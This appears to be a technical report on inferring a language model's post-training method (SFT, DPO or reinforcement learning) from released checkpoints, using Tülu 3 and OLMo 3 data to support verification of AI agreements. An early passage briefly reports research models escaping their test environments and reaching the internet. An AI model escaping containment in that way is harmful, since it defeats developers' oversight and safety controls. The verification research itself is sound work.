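# Open model checkpoints as labelled data for inferring how a language model was post-trained

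## What training forensics asks and what makes a checkpoint usable as evidence

Training forensics means working out how a developer trained a language model by studying the finished model. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training changes the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Chat models generally go through two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model from a huge body of text, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

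In this report, training forensics means using a model's weights, and perhaps an earlier checkpoint of the same model, to infer which post-training method produced the model. The main candidates are imitation of written answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Some developers publish their checkpoints stage by stage and say which method they applied between one and the next. Researchers can use these checkpoints as labelled data by running a test on them and counting how often it identifies the method correctly.

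### Why anyone would check

Proposed agreements to limit frontier AI mostly regulate the amount of computation used in training, and some have a separate rule for post-training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation) and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training an existing model.

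A rule could also name the method. A treaty might forbid reinforcement learning on the largest models, or a company might promise to pause it. OpenAI has done something close to the latter. According to a company statement reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October 2026, 11 days after it had stopped because a research model got onto the internet. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* an earlier slowdown that also followed a model's escape from its test environment. The dates of the autumn pause come from OpenAI itself. Outside evaluators do sometimes get access. METR and Redwood Research found holes in the company's internal system in a pilot review, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier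 AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported.

Developers' claims about their models are generally hard to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model developers and found that an outsider could validate 21% of them using the material released alongside. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* stated in 2024 that a developer had no technical way to prove to anyone else how it had trained a model.

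Most work on closing that gap focuses on monitoring training rather than examining the finished weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include some audit of declared training runs, either a cryptographic proof of training or a re-run of the declared work. Re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concentrate on pretraining and say only that post-training may need attention later.

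The small scale of some post-training makes this worse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, restrict their six layers of verification mainly to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, because smaller jobs can fall within the margins of error. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a violator could break a rule on fine-tuning or other post-training with only a few compromised chips.

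FlexHEG is a proposed security system that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second processor would issue verifiable "receipts" of which data went into the chip and what the chip did with them. An inspector could in principle learn from the receipts whether a model went through reinforcement learning. Aarne and Petrie also list the amount of reinforcement learning among the things a developer might prove. But Petrie and colleagues caution that simply knowing that reinforcement learning took place "may not be very useful", at least until research ties safety properties to particular training methods.

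That caution also applies to any test on weights. One developer may use reinforcement learning to reward correct arithmetic and another to reward keeping users in conversation, and a test that returns "reinforcement learning" for both models does not separate them. The use of reinforcement learning is therefore a weak proxy under a rule about safety, although it is exactly what is in dispute when a developer has promised "no reinforcement learning until further notice". Baker and colleagues add that an overseer may need the training history as well as the behaviour, to learn whether a model is open to misuse because someone trained its safeguards away or because the safeguards never worked.

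### What each method trains on

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. If the text contains "The capital of France is Paris", training adjusts the model's weights so that "Paris" becomes more probable after "is". The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

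Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. Each training example pairs a request with a good answer, such as "Name a noble gas" with "Argon", and the model learns to imitate the answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, explains that trainers typically count errors only on the answer. SFT then minimizes −Σ log p(answer token | request, earlier answer tokens).

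Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons, such as people's rankings of a curt and a helpful reply to a customer's complaint. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict such rankings. The language model then writes new replies to many complaints, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to Lambert, SFT trains the model to produce a specific answer one token at a time, while RLHF trains it on which of several complete answers is better and which to avoid.

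Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison and drops most of the machinery. Its training example is a triplet: the complaint, the better reply, the worse reply. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. The loss for one triplet is

−log σ( β [ log π(better)/π₀(better) − log π(worse)/π₀(worse) ] )

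where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it (normally the model as it stood before the stage), σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model raises the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against where it started. Both replies are fixed before training begins. Whether a rule on "reinforcement learning" ought to cover DPO is therefore a real drafting problem, since DPO pursues much the same end as RLHF without the trial and error.

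In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. Each training example is a problem with a checkable answer, such as 17 × 24, but no worked solution. The model writes out its working, and a program awards 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Applying reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT first is called RL-Zero.

Either kind of reinforcement learning can use PPO or GRPO to update the model's weights. PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares each answer's score with the score predicted by a second network, the critic. It makes answers that beat the prediction more probable and those that fall short less probable, and it limits the size of each step. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean,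 then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries 17 × 24 eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, about +1.3, and each wrong one gets about −0.8. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

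SFT and DPO push the model towards or away from text that existed beforehand, while RLHF and RLVR train it on text it has just produced. We can reasonably hope that this difference leaves a trace in the weights, and we can use the released checkpoints to test whether it does.

### Anchors, updates and stored numbers

The anchor of a training stage is the exact checkpoint from which the stage started. The update, which many papers call the delta, is each weight's value after the stage minus its value in the anchor. A labelled pair is an anchor and the checkpoint after it, labelled with the developer's statement of the method used between them.

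The simplest thing to measure about an update is its size. Relative displacement is the length of the update divided by the length of the anchor's weights, with both treated as long lists of coordinates:

relative displacement = ‖θ_after − θ_anchor‖ / ‖θ_anchor‖

A toy model with two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight vector of length 5. If training moves the second weight to 4.005, the relative displacement is 0.005/5, or one thousandth.

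Real stages differ enormously on this measure. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released checkpoints with the ones just before them and found displacements of about 0.37 for long stretches of pretraining, about 0.15 for SFT, 0.0006 to 0.0015 for RL-Zero runs, and somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.001 for DPO stages. Size alone doesn't identify the stage, however, because it also depends on how long the developer trained and at what learning rate (the size of each training step). In the paper's controlled runs on a small model, SFT passed through a displacement of 0.001, as did every other method. A classifier that had learned only size would therefore misclassify a short SFT run at a low learning rate. It would also struggle to tell DPO from reinforcement learning, because their ranges overlap.

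Most open models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, which can hide small updates. Near 0.02, the values it can hold are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight there by 0.00001, rounding on saving usually returns it to its old value. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value a training stage left unchanged, and part of it can come from this rounding rather than from the training method.

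### What makes a label usable

A published checkpoint with a method's name attached isn't yet evidence. Four things have to hold.

The exact anchor has to be public. Suppose a developer trains a base model with SFT and then DPO, but releases only the base and the final model. With displacements like those above, subtracting the base gives an update of about 0.15, of which DPO contributed at most 0.001. More than 99% of the update's length comes from SFT, even if the final model is labelled as DPO.

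Only one training method should have been applied between the two checkpoints. This can be hard to establish because the methods overlap. In rejection sampling, which Lambert covers in a chapter, the model generates several answers, a reward model scores them, and the model is then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the best ones. This stage uses the same loss as SFT, but it trains on the model's own text, scored as in reinforcement learning. Labelling the stage "SFT" is accurate but could still mislead a classifier.

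The developer has to document the training recipe, including the data, loss, batch size, learning rate and length of training, because the same method can be run in very different ways. Shiromani found that a developer's published DPO recipe and a plain DPO recipe, run from the same anchor, gave updates of equal size whose effects on the model's predictions differed about fivefold. Without the recipe, a researcher can't tell whether two checkpoints differ because of the method or because of how it was run. A full recipe also lets someone else rerun the stage and see whether the result matches. This matters because a label is only a developer's statement, and forensics is supposed to work without relying on such statements.

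Last, an analyst needs to know the number format of both the saved files and the training itself. Some trainers keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights during training and round it at the end. Others keep the weights in bf16 throughout, so small updates are lost to rounding at each step. In Shiromani's runs, keeping the weights in bf16 left between 36% and 99% of them unchanged, depending on the learning rate, under both SFT and DPO. An analyst therefore has to rule out this rounding effect before attributing high sparsity to a particular training method.

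### Levels of access

Teaching slides from USC INK Lab, which use the phrase "language model forensics", sort models into fully open ones (weights, data and training code), open-weight ones, and closed ones that only take in and return text. A slightly different division is more useful for choosing a method, because that choice depends heavily on the anchor.

A researcher who has both the weights and the anchor can compute the update and measure any of its properties. Displacement and sparsity can be measured only with this level of access.

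A researcher who has only the final model's weights has no earlier checkpoint to subtract from them. They can still run the model on any input, as often as needed, record its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and look for statistical oddities in the weights. Sometimes a published base model from the same developer looks like a plausible anchor, but using it is a guess, and a wrong guess brings back the problem of the missing SFT stage.

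A researcher with access only to a model's outputs sees text and, at best, the probabilities of some tokens. The public has only this access to most frontier models. The evidence is weaker, and an uncooperative developer has some control over it. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognize test queries from the prompts or the network address and answer them differently, though they grant that recognizing tests may be difficult.

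An inspector working under an agreement could have better evidence than the public has. Petrie and colleagues describe a form of verification in which a developer shares detailed logs of a whole training run, including snapshots of the weights. Snapshots from the start and end of a stage would give the inspector an anchor and its successor. The logs would presumably also name the training method, so a test on the weights would mainly serve to catch false logs.

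## Tülu 3: one recipe released stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released its Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the recipe, which takes Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights (8B, 70B and 405B) through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, a name the paper introduced. Each size therefore gives three labelled pairs: base to SFT, SFT to DPO, and DPO to RLVR. The nine pairs share most of their data and code, so they provide much less evidence than nine independent tests would.

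The release largely meets the four conditions for a usable label. Ai2's model card *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B* identifies the anchor by listing the 8B DPO checkpoint as the final model's parent. Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* gives "(almost) the exact command" for most stages, and each command applies one method. The SFT and DPO commands set bf16 mixed precision, which normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. The anchor is a little less certain for the 405B models. Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* lists the released DPO checkpoint as the parent, but the published command loads an internal folder called "405b_dpo_v4", so outsiders have to trust that the two are the same model.

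### Data and settings

For SFT, Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts with answers from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o, and trained on the whole set twice. They did this with five random seeds at 8B and three at 70B, and released the best result at each size. At 70B, the average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across seeds. The other runs would have been useful for measuring how much checkpoints differ when only the seed changes, but the release lists only one SFT checkpoint per size.

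To build the DPO pairs, they had four models answer each prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean became the better reply, and a random lower-rated answer became the worse one. Their loss differs from plain DPO in one respect, which is that it divides each term by the length of the reply in tokens:

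−log σ( (β/|better|) log π(better)/π₀(better) − (β/|worse|) log π(worse)/π₀(worse) )

The division is meant to offset a bias towards long replies. They set β to 5 at both sizes.

The table gives the settings at 8B and 70B. The numbers of steps follow from dividing the examples by the batch size.

| Stage | Size | Training examples | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
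| SFT | 8B | 939,344 prompts, twice | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | about 14,700 |
| SFT | 70B | 939,344 prompts, twice | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | about 14,700 |
| DPO | 8B | 271,409 pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | about 2,100 |
| DPO | 70B | 334,302 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | about 2,600 |
| RLVR | 8B | 29,946 prompts, reused | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 224 | at most about 450 batches, on the paper's figures |
| RLVR | 70B | 29,946 prompts, reused | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 640 | at most 625 batches |

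### The RLVR stage, step by step

Half of the RLVR prompts are mathematics problems, with 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The other 14,973 are ordinary requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues put worked examples before each mathematics problem to get the model to reason before it answers.

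The model then writes an answer of up to 2,048 tokens, and a program checks it. On GSM8K, the program extracts the last number and compares it with the correct one. Each type of constraint has its own checking function. A correct answer gets a reward of 10, a wrong one gets 0, and one cut off at the length limit gets a penalty of 10.

The stage maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β KL[ π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ]

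where v is the reward for answer y to prompt x and π_ref is a frozen copy of the DPO checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and β sets the price of moving.

PPO uses these scores to update the model. If its critic predicts a score of 6 on a problem and the answer scores 10, the answer's advantage, or the amount by which it beat the prediction, is roughly 4. The trainer rescales the advantages across the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the answer, so a token that started at 0.50 gets no further push beyond 0.60. The trainer makes four passes over each batch, then moves on to newer answers. Writing and training run in parallel, so the answers always come from a slightly older copy of the model.

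The critic starts as a copy of a reward model that Ai2 trained on the preference pairs for the 8B model. The reward model's scores aren't part of the reward, because Lambert and colleagues found that adding them made the results noisier. The label "RLVR" is therefore accurate, although some preference data influenced this stage through the critic.

The number of steps is less certain, because the paper and the model card both give 100,000 answers for the 8B run, while the command published by Ai2 sets 10 million. Lambert and colleagues evaluated the 8B model every 100 steps and the 70B model every 40, and kept a checkpoint that scored well rather than the last one. The planned length still matters because the learning rate falls linearly over the planned run, so it would have fallen much more slowly with 10 million answers than with 100,000. Anyone repeating the stage also needs the old constraint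 checkers, which Ai2 has since replaced.

The published values of β for the 70B run also differ. The paper's text gives 0.7, but its table of settings and Ai2's command both give 0.07.

The RLVR label also covers stages that changed the model by very different amounts. At 8B, RLVR raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. At 70B, it left GSM8K at 93.5 and moved the overall average from 75.9 to 76.0, and the KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the lower learning rate. The 405B run used only the MATH prompts and raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3. If a test detects RLVR at 8B but not at 70B, the reason may be that RLVR changed the 70B model very little.

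### A second reinforcement-learning branch

Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* says that Ai2 released Tülu 3.1 8B on 12 February 2025 and trained it with GRPO. The published command starts from the same 8B DPO checkpoint as Tülu 3 8B and uses the same prompts. The two models are therefore a rare case of different reinforcement-learning algorithms applied to the same starting checkpoint.

However, Ai2 changed more than the algorithm. It also raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and held it constant, cut β from 0.05 to 0.01, and dropped the penalty for unfinished answers, so a difference between the two updates might not come from the algorithm. The two branches are more useful for checking consistency, since a test that detects reinforcement learning should give both the same label.

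### Counting the weights that stayed put

Researchers have begun to use staged releases like this one as ready-made experiments. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used twelve open checkpoints from three series to compare how often models make up citations before and after post-training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, looked at the weights. They measured update sparsity:

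sparsity = 1 − ‖θ_after − θ_anchor‖₀ / n

Here n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. If training changes four weights by 0, 0.000004, 0.00003 and 0.0002, the first two count as unchanged and the sparsity is 50%.

They applied the measure to ten released pairs. In the table, "online" means the model wrote new answers during training. KTO, ORPO and SimPO are related to DPO and also learn from fixed answers. PRIME is an online method that scores the steps of an answer as well as its result.

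| Method | Anchor | Checkpoint after the stage | Online | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 8B DPO | no | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B SFT | Tülu 3 70B DPO | no | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B SFT | Eurus 7B KTO | no | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B SFT | Llama 3 8B KTO | no | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B SimPO | no | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B base | Mistral ORPO beta | no | 76.9% |
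| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B Instruct | DeepSeekMath 7B RL | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-V3 base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B SFT | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | yes | 80.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B SFT | Eurus-2 7B PRIME | yes | 77.0% |

In three SFT stages, including Tülu's at 8B and 70B, only 6 to 15% of the weights stayed the same. The gap between 15% and 68.5% looks like a good basis for a classifier.

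However, it only separates SFT from everything else. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, and both of their Tülu figures, 81.4% and 95.2%, measure the DPO stage rather than RLVR. Their tables have no figure for Tülu's RLVR stage, although Ai2 released the checkpoints from before and after it.

Online reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 86.0% of the weights unchanged, while DPO and its relatives, which train on fixed answers, left 76.9 to 96.0%. These ranges overlap heavily, so a value of 80% fits either. In a separate experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO from the Eurus-2 7B SFT checkpoint, which PRIME also started from. DPO left 87.1% of the weights unchanged and PRIME 77.0%. The two runs also used different data, but the result does not support the idea that sparsity is specific to online reinforcement learning.

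The figures also depend on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the Tülu figures fall to 76.0% at 8B and 87.6% at 70B. The figure for the Math-Shepherd PPO model falls from 80.8% to 52.5%, and the figure for the Eurus KTO model from 96.0% to 71.8%. The fixed tolerance mostly affects weights close to zero, where bf16 can store very small changes. The section on Qwen describes a count that allows for this.

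The published figures also contain some errors. The main table gives 86.5% for a SimPO model trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, but a more detailed appendix table gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a different one. The appendix also lists a second ORPO model at 53.2%, well below the paper's stated minimum of 68.5%. Correcting these errors still leaves a gap to SFT, but a narrower one than the paper's stated range suggests.

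### Why so few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is the training data. They argue that if a model already gives high probability to the text it trains on, its weights need to change little. Online reinforcement learning meets this condition because it trains on the model's own answers. DPO can meet it if an earlier SFT stage has brought the model close to the data. Ordinary SFT trains the model on text it would have been unlikely to write.

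They tested several other explanations for the sparsity. Removing the KL penalty, which restrains training, made little difference. A GRPO variant trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They also report no large effect from gradient clipping, which restrains training by capping the size of each step's gradient. To check whether training was just too short, they measured sparsity across 21 checkpoints of the PRIME run. It fell as training went on but seemed to level off at around 80%. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still at 86.0% after a far longer run with no SFT before it.

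Their most direct tests change the data but keep the training method. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers by rejection sampling left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. RAFT++, a published method that repeats the same procedure in rounds, left 69.4% unchanged. By contrast, they report that DPO on unfamiliar data left only 7.7% of Zephyr-7B-beta's weights unchanged according to their table, and 6.8% according to their text.

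If this explanation is right, update sparsity measures how close the training text was to the model's own outputs, and the training method affects it only indirectly. Fine-tuning a model on its own best answers would then look like reinforcement learning, and running DPO on another model's replies might look like SFT.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. The Mistral model in the table was trained with ORPO on fixed answers, starting from a base model without an SFT stage to bring it close to the data, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same.

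Tülu's own DPO stage is another awkward case. Mukherjee and colleagues class its data as close to the model, but Lambert and colleagues mark only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs at 8B (about 7%) as containing a reply from the Tülu SFT model. At least 107,165 pairs (39%) use prompts from sources not used in SFT. The SFT stage may still have brought the model close enough to these replies. Ai2 published both the replies and the SFT checkpoint, so anyone can check this by computing the probability that the checkpoint assigns to them.

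The learning rate could instead explain the difference, and the Tülu pairs can't rule this out. At both sizes, Ai2 ran SFT at ten times the learning rate of DPO and for about six or seven times as many steps. With those settings, SFT would probably have changed more weights than DPO whatever text it used. This is consistent with Shiromani's bf16 runs, in which sparsity varied widely with the learning rate. Separating the two explanations would require an SFT run at DPO's learning rate and length, which the Tülu release doesn't include.

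### Is the gap between 8B and 70B about size?

Mukherjee and colleagues observe that larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, but note that training settings aren't always public. Tülu's settings are public, and its two rows are the only ones in their table that come from one recipe at two sizes, but the two models differ in more than size.

Lambert and colleagues used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 8B and 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 70B. Adam, the optimizer that most trainers use, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. To move a weight by more than the tolerance of 0.00001, the 8B run therefore needs about 20 full-sized steps in the same direction, and the 70B run needs about 50. The 70B run had about a quarter more steps, but the total movement available to it, calculated as peak learning rate times number of steps, was still only about half that of the 8B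 run.

The tolerance doesn't fully explain the gap, which remains at a tolerance of 0.00000001 (76.0% against 87.6%). A lower learning rate would also produce a gap at that tolerance, because more of the changes would be small enough for rounding to bf16 to erase. The data also differed. The 70B mix added 82,783 pairs built on real user requests that SFT hadn't used, and left out 19,890 pairs aimed at following precise instructions.

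Other DPO runs by Mukherjee and colleagues show how much training settings can change sparsity at a fixed model size. They started from the same 8B SFT checkpoint and used Tülu's preference data, but with a batch size of 32 instead of 128, so each pass over the data took about four times as many steps. In these runs, 63.3% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 81.4% in Ai2's release. This 18-point difference is larger than the 14-point difference between the released 8B and 70B models. Two runs with different seeds both gave 63.3%, so chance is an unlikely cause. When they switched to a different set of preference data, 85.4% of the weights stayed the same.

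Learning rate alone could therefore explain the gap between 8B and 70B, but nobody can confirm this from the two released pairs. While choosing settings, Lambert and colleagues came close to running the necessary control when they trained 70B models with DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the 8B learning rate, on an older SFT checkpoint. With the final data mix, the model averaged 71.14 at this rate and 74.35 at 2 × 10⁻⁷, so they chose the lower rate. The list of released checkpoints has only one 70B DPO model.

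The 405B pair allows a partial test of whether larger models have sparser updates. According to Ai2's command, its DPO stage used the same learning rate as the 70B stage, 2 × 10⁻⁷, but twice the batch size, and so fewer steps for the same amount of data. If larger models do have sparser updates, both the size and the shorter run should push the 405B figure above 95.2%. A lower figure would count against size as the cause, but a higher one could be due to either the size or the shorter run.

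## OLMo 3: several training routes from one base model

Tülu 3 applies its three methods in sequence, so no two start from the same checkpoint. Ai2's later release, OLMo 3, has several training routes from one base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights, which Ai2 published with the data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training. Three routes lead from the 7B base model. The Think route produces a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. For the third route, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning to the base model itself, in separate runs on different tasks.

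| 7B checkpoint | Anchor | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | base | SFT |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | DPO |
| Think | Think DPO | RLVR |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | SFT |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | DPO |
| Instruct | Instruct DPO, probably | RLVR |
| RL-Zero Math, Code, IF (instruction following), General and Mix | base | RLVR |

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct line from the Think SFT model because doing so raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a trial.

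Models from different families differ in architecture, pretraining data and the typical size of their weights, so a classifier can learn to recognize the family instead of the post-training method. OLMo 3 removes this easy shortcut because the Think SFT model and the five RL-Zero runs share all three. Reinforcement learning also appears in two positions, after DPO and directly on the base model. A test that detects it in only one position is probably responding to something else in the pipeline.

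In the tree, though, DPO and reinforcement learning never start from the same checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues did make that comparison in a side experiment. They ran RLVR for 1,000 steps straight from the Think SFT model and got an average score of 71.9, against 74.1 when DPO came first. In another experiment, they continued ordinary SFT from an SFT checkpoint, using only the preferred replies from their DPO data. The average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO from the same checkpoint raised it to 72.9. The updates from these runs would make excellent labelled pairs, especially those from the second experiment, where both runs use the same preferred replies.

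### How exact the labels are

The DPO checkpoint that the final Instruct model was trained from is slightly uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that gave better answers in informal testing, then chose the best result. If the released Instruct model came from a different candidate than the released DPO checkpoint, subtracting that checkpoint would mix the difference between two DPO runs into the "RLVR" update. DPO and RLVR moved the weights by similar amounts in this release, so the error could be large.

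The label "RLVR" also covers more than automatic checks. Programs score the mathematics, code and instruction-following answers, but another language model scores the general chat answers between 0 and 1. Chat makes up about 20% of the 104,869 prompts for Think and 29% of the 171,950 for Instruct. Even with a test that could separate RLVR from RLHF, it would be unclear which label to give these stages.

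OLMo 3's reinforcement learning algorithm, OlmoRL, builds on GRPO but has no KL penalty and does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight answers to 17 × 24 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation would make these about +1.3 and −0.8. Tülu 3 used PPO with a KL penalty, so the two releases cover rather different versions of reinforcement learning.

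Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the base model's midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data. The RL-Zero runs had no separate SFT stage, but they started from a model that had already learned to predict some of the kind of text used in SFT.

At least one RL-Zero run also has public intermediate checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses five from the Code run, covering 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was given a list of entities, each paired with a task, and asked for one entity's task. With ten pairs, accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over the run. The paper also trains probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to find the right answer. A probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 accuracy at later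 checkpoints, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A forensic classifier trained on activations from one step may therefore be less accurate at later steps of the same run.

### Leverage

The OLMo 3 tree makes it possible to compare methods by what their updates do, as well as by how large they are. Shiromani measured size as relative displacement and effect as leverage. Leverage compares the update's effect on the model's predictions with that of a random update of the same length:

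c(Δ) = ½ · mean over t of Var( J_t Δ ) / (relative displacement)²

leverage = c(Δ) / c(random)

Here Δ is the update and t is a position in a fixed test text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. J_t Δ lists how fast each score changes as the weights start to move from the anchor along the update. Var is the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability.

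Suppose two possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.5. If an update raises one token's score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, the variance of the changes is 0.04. Half of that, 0.02, is approximately the KL divergence between the new and old predictions. Raising both scores by 0.2 gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Averaging over positions and dividing by the squared displacement gives c, the effect per unit of squared distance. Shiromani then calculates c for several random directions from the same anchor and divides the update's c by their mean to get its leverage. A leverage of 1 means the update is no more effective than random noise of the same size. Because the effect grows with the square of the distance, a leverage of 400 means a random update would have to be 20 times as long to change the predictions as much.

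The main test text has about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code. Calculating leverage, like calculating displacement, requires the anchor.

Think SFT has a leverage of 5.4 and RL-Zero Math has 710, but SFT moved the weights more than a hundred times as far. Multiplying leverage by squared displacement suggests that SFT changed the predictions about a hundred times as much overall, so a training route with low leverage can still have a large effect. This estimate is rough because the formula is accurate for small movements and SFT's was not small.

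### The released values

Shiromani measured OLMo 3 at 7B, Tülu 3 at 8B and Zephyr 7B, a chat model that Hugging Face trained from a Mistral base model using DPO. "Weights unchanged" counts stored values that are identical in both files.

| Update | Relative displacement | Weights unchanged | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo 3, longer window | 0.383 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Pretraining, OLMo 3, shorter window | 0.371 | 0% | 0.78 |
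| SFT, OLMo 3 Think | 0.150 | 1% | 5.4 |
| SFT, OLMo 3 Instruct, from the base | 0.162 | 1% | 5.7 |
| RL-Zero General | 0.00064 | 72% | 1,508 |
| RL-Zero Mix | 0.00090 | 67% | 1,018 |
| RL-Zero Math | 0.00127 | 58% | 710 |
| RL-Zero IF | 0.00138 | 55% | 419 |
| RL-Zero Code | 0.00151 | 53% | 388 |
| RLVR after DPO, OLMo 3 Think | 0.00081 | 68% | 410 |
| RLVR after DPO, Tülu 3 | 0.00071 | 79% | 621 |
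| RLVR after DPO, OLMo 3 Instruct | 0.00108 | 61% | 665 |
| DPO, Zephyr | 0.00140 | 26% | 378 |
| DPO, OLMo 3 Think | 0.00038 | 79% | 3,304 |
| DPO, OLMo 3 Instruct | 0.00088 | 67% | 6,165 |
| DPO, Tülu 3 | 0.00084 | 76% | 22,570 |

SFT moved the weights about a hundred times as far as any DPO or reinforcement-learning stage in the table, but had less than a sixtieth of the leverage.

The two SFT rows are weaker evidence for that gap than they appear because they overlap. Shiromani measured Instruct SFT from the base, but Ai2 trained it from Think SFT, so the Instruct row includes the whole Think SFT update plus a further stage. If that further stage moved the weights at right angles to the Think SFT update, its displacement was only about 0.06. The pretraining windows also overlap, since both end at the final base and the longer one contains the shorter.

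Other measurements in the paper also narrow the gap. Tülu 3's SFT stage at 8B had a displacement of 0.026, about eight times the 0.0032 reached by a 1.5B Nvidia model trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning.

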